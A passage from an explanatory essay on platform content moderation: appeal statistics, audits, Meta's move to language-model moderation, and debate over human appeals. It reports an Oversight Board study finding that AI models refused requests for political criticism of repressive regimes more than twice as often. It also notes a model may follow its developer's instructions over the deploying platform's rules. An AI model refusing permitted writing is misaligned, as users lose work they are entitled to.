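The high rate for violence fits the argument that such rules are hard to apply, but the Centre also handled easy cases. For example, it upheld TikTok's suspension of a Dutch user who had praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment. The low rate for misinformation doesn't mean those rules are clearer, because platforms now ban only some false claims, so a user can be right that a post is false and still lose the dispute.

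These figures come from disputes that people chose to bring, and three campaign groups account for about half of the reviewed cases about content that platforms left up. One of them, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84 percent of its cases, presumably in part because it knew what to look for. Because the cases are self-selected, the Centre's 55 percent for removals on Facebook is compatible with Meta's estimate of 9 percent. The Centre's cases are good evidence that platforms misapply their rules in recurring ways, but they are not a reliable measure of how often this happens.

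Researchers can avoid this selection by choosing a set of texts and sending it to several moderation services. Neumann and colleagues cite one such audit, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann et al., 2025), which found that commercial services both over-moderate and under-moderate hate speech aimed at particular groups. A website that buys such a service can therefore make both kinds of error, and moving the threshold would reduce one but increase the other.

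Complaints can reveal problems that a global average hides. In *Meta Must Stop Silencing Reproductive Health Information*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Pinsof and York (2026) say that merely discussing prescription drugs, abortion care or one's own medical experiences on Meta's platforms can lead to removals and account restrictions. A few thousand wrongly removed posts about abortion pills would hardly affect an average dominated by spam. But complaints can't establish an error rate, and a user who has lost a post usually can't tell whether Meta misapplied its rule on drugs or wrote it too broadly. The Centre's results on restricted goods make misapplication plausible, though they don't separate medical posts from the rest.

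### The move to language models

Meta has documented its use of language models more fully than most platforms. In 2025 it used them to clear posts from the human review queue when it was confident that the posts broke no rule. In March 2026 it began deploying more advanced systems and reducing its use of outside contractors. In early tests, these systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human teams and cut error rates by more than 60 percent, according to daily.dev. People still oversee high-risk decisions such as appeals over disabled accounts.

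Meta also credits language models with a fall in the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11 percent of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Meta's own measurements are encouraging, but sexual solicitation and nudity are easier to define than the glorification of violence, and good results on them don't necessarily carry over.

The most obvious argument for automation is speed. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024. If they had made all the automated removals by hand, each would have had to remove about 200 posts every working day and look through far more harmless ones to find them, while the violating posts stayed up.

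Automation can also spare some people from watching beheadings and child abuse for a living, a benefit that even critics of automation accept. Others still have to watch this material to label samples and hear appeals. A single model is also more consistent than a thousand moderators, but that consistency is a disadvantage when something breaks. Meta reported that a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled its wrong removals.

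Early in the pandemic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that automated moderation had to be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. It returned to the subject in July 2026 in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026).

In October 2026, Meta's Oversight Board was receiving public comments for an inquiry into how platforms should use language models in moderation while respecting human rights. CyberWell, a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, submitted *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, which welcomes the prospect of faster review and better explanations to users but warns about coded language. Its example is an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the words "6 million" and a juice box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" sounds similar. A model that missed this might detect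 a historical figure, a cartoonish dance and a drink, and exempt a video that celebrates mass murder.

The Oversight Board's finished study of language models, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), examines what models from five companies will write about governments. According to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026), the models refused requests for political criticism more than twice as often when the criticism concerned repressive regimes. A model that often refuses to write such criticism might also remove too much of it when moderating, but the study didn't test that.

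### Deliberation and appeal

Neumann and colleagues object to policy-as-prompt because they see moderation as a way for a community to govern itself. Moderators argue about hard cases, users appeal, and the rules change as a result. A prompt contains the outcome of those arguments at one moment, and a model that applies it doesn't continue them, so better accuracy wouldn't answer the objection.

They also doubt that a platform fully controls a model through its prompt. A general-purpose model gives its developer's instructions priority over those of the business that uses it. If a platform permits graphic evidence of war crimes but the developer's instructions discourage graphic material, the model may not follow the platform's rule, even though nobody at the platform chose that outcome. In communities run by volunteers, they expect that moderators who stop applying the rules will also stop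 learning how members speak and what they object to, and so will become worse at revising the rules.

Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist or supplement human decisions, because a model can't take responsibility for a removal. They have no experiment to support this, and their point about responsibility is weaker than they suggest. A contractor who spends a few seconds on a post isn't answerable to the user either. The company is responsible in both cases, and it can let users appeal an automated removal to a person.

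The argument for keeping people in the appeals process is stronger. A second model with the same prompt would have confirmed the removal of the Khamenei cartoon, and Meta allowed the slogan again only after the Oversight Board had heard the case. But software had closed the user's first appeal before anyone read it, so formally including people in the process isn't enough. A language model might have helped by detecting that many removed posts contained the same two words and sending a few of those posts to someone with the authority to change the rule.
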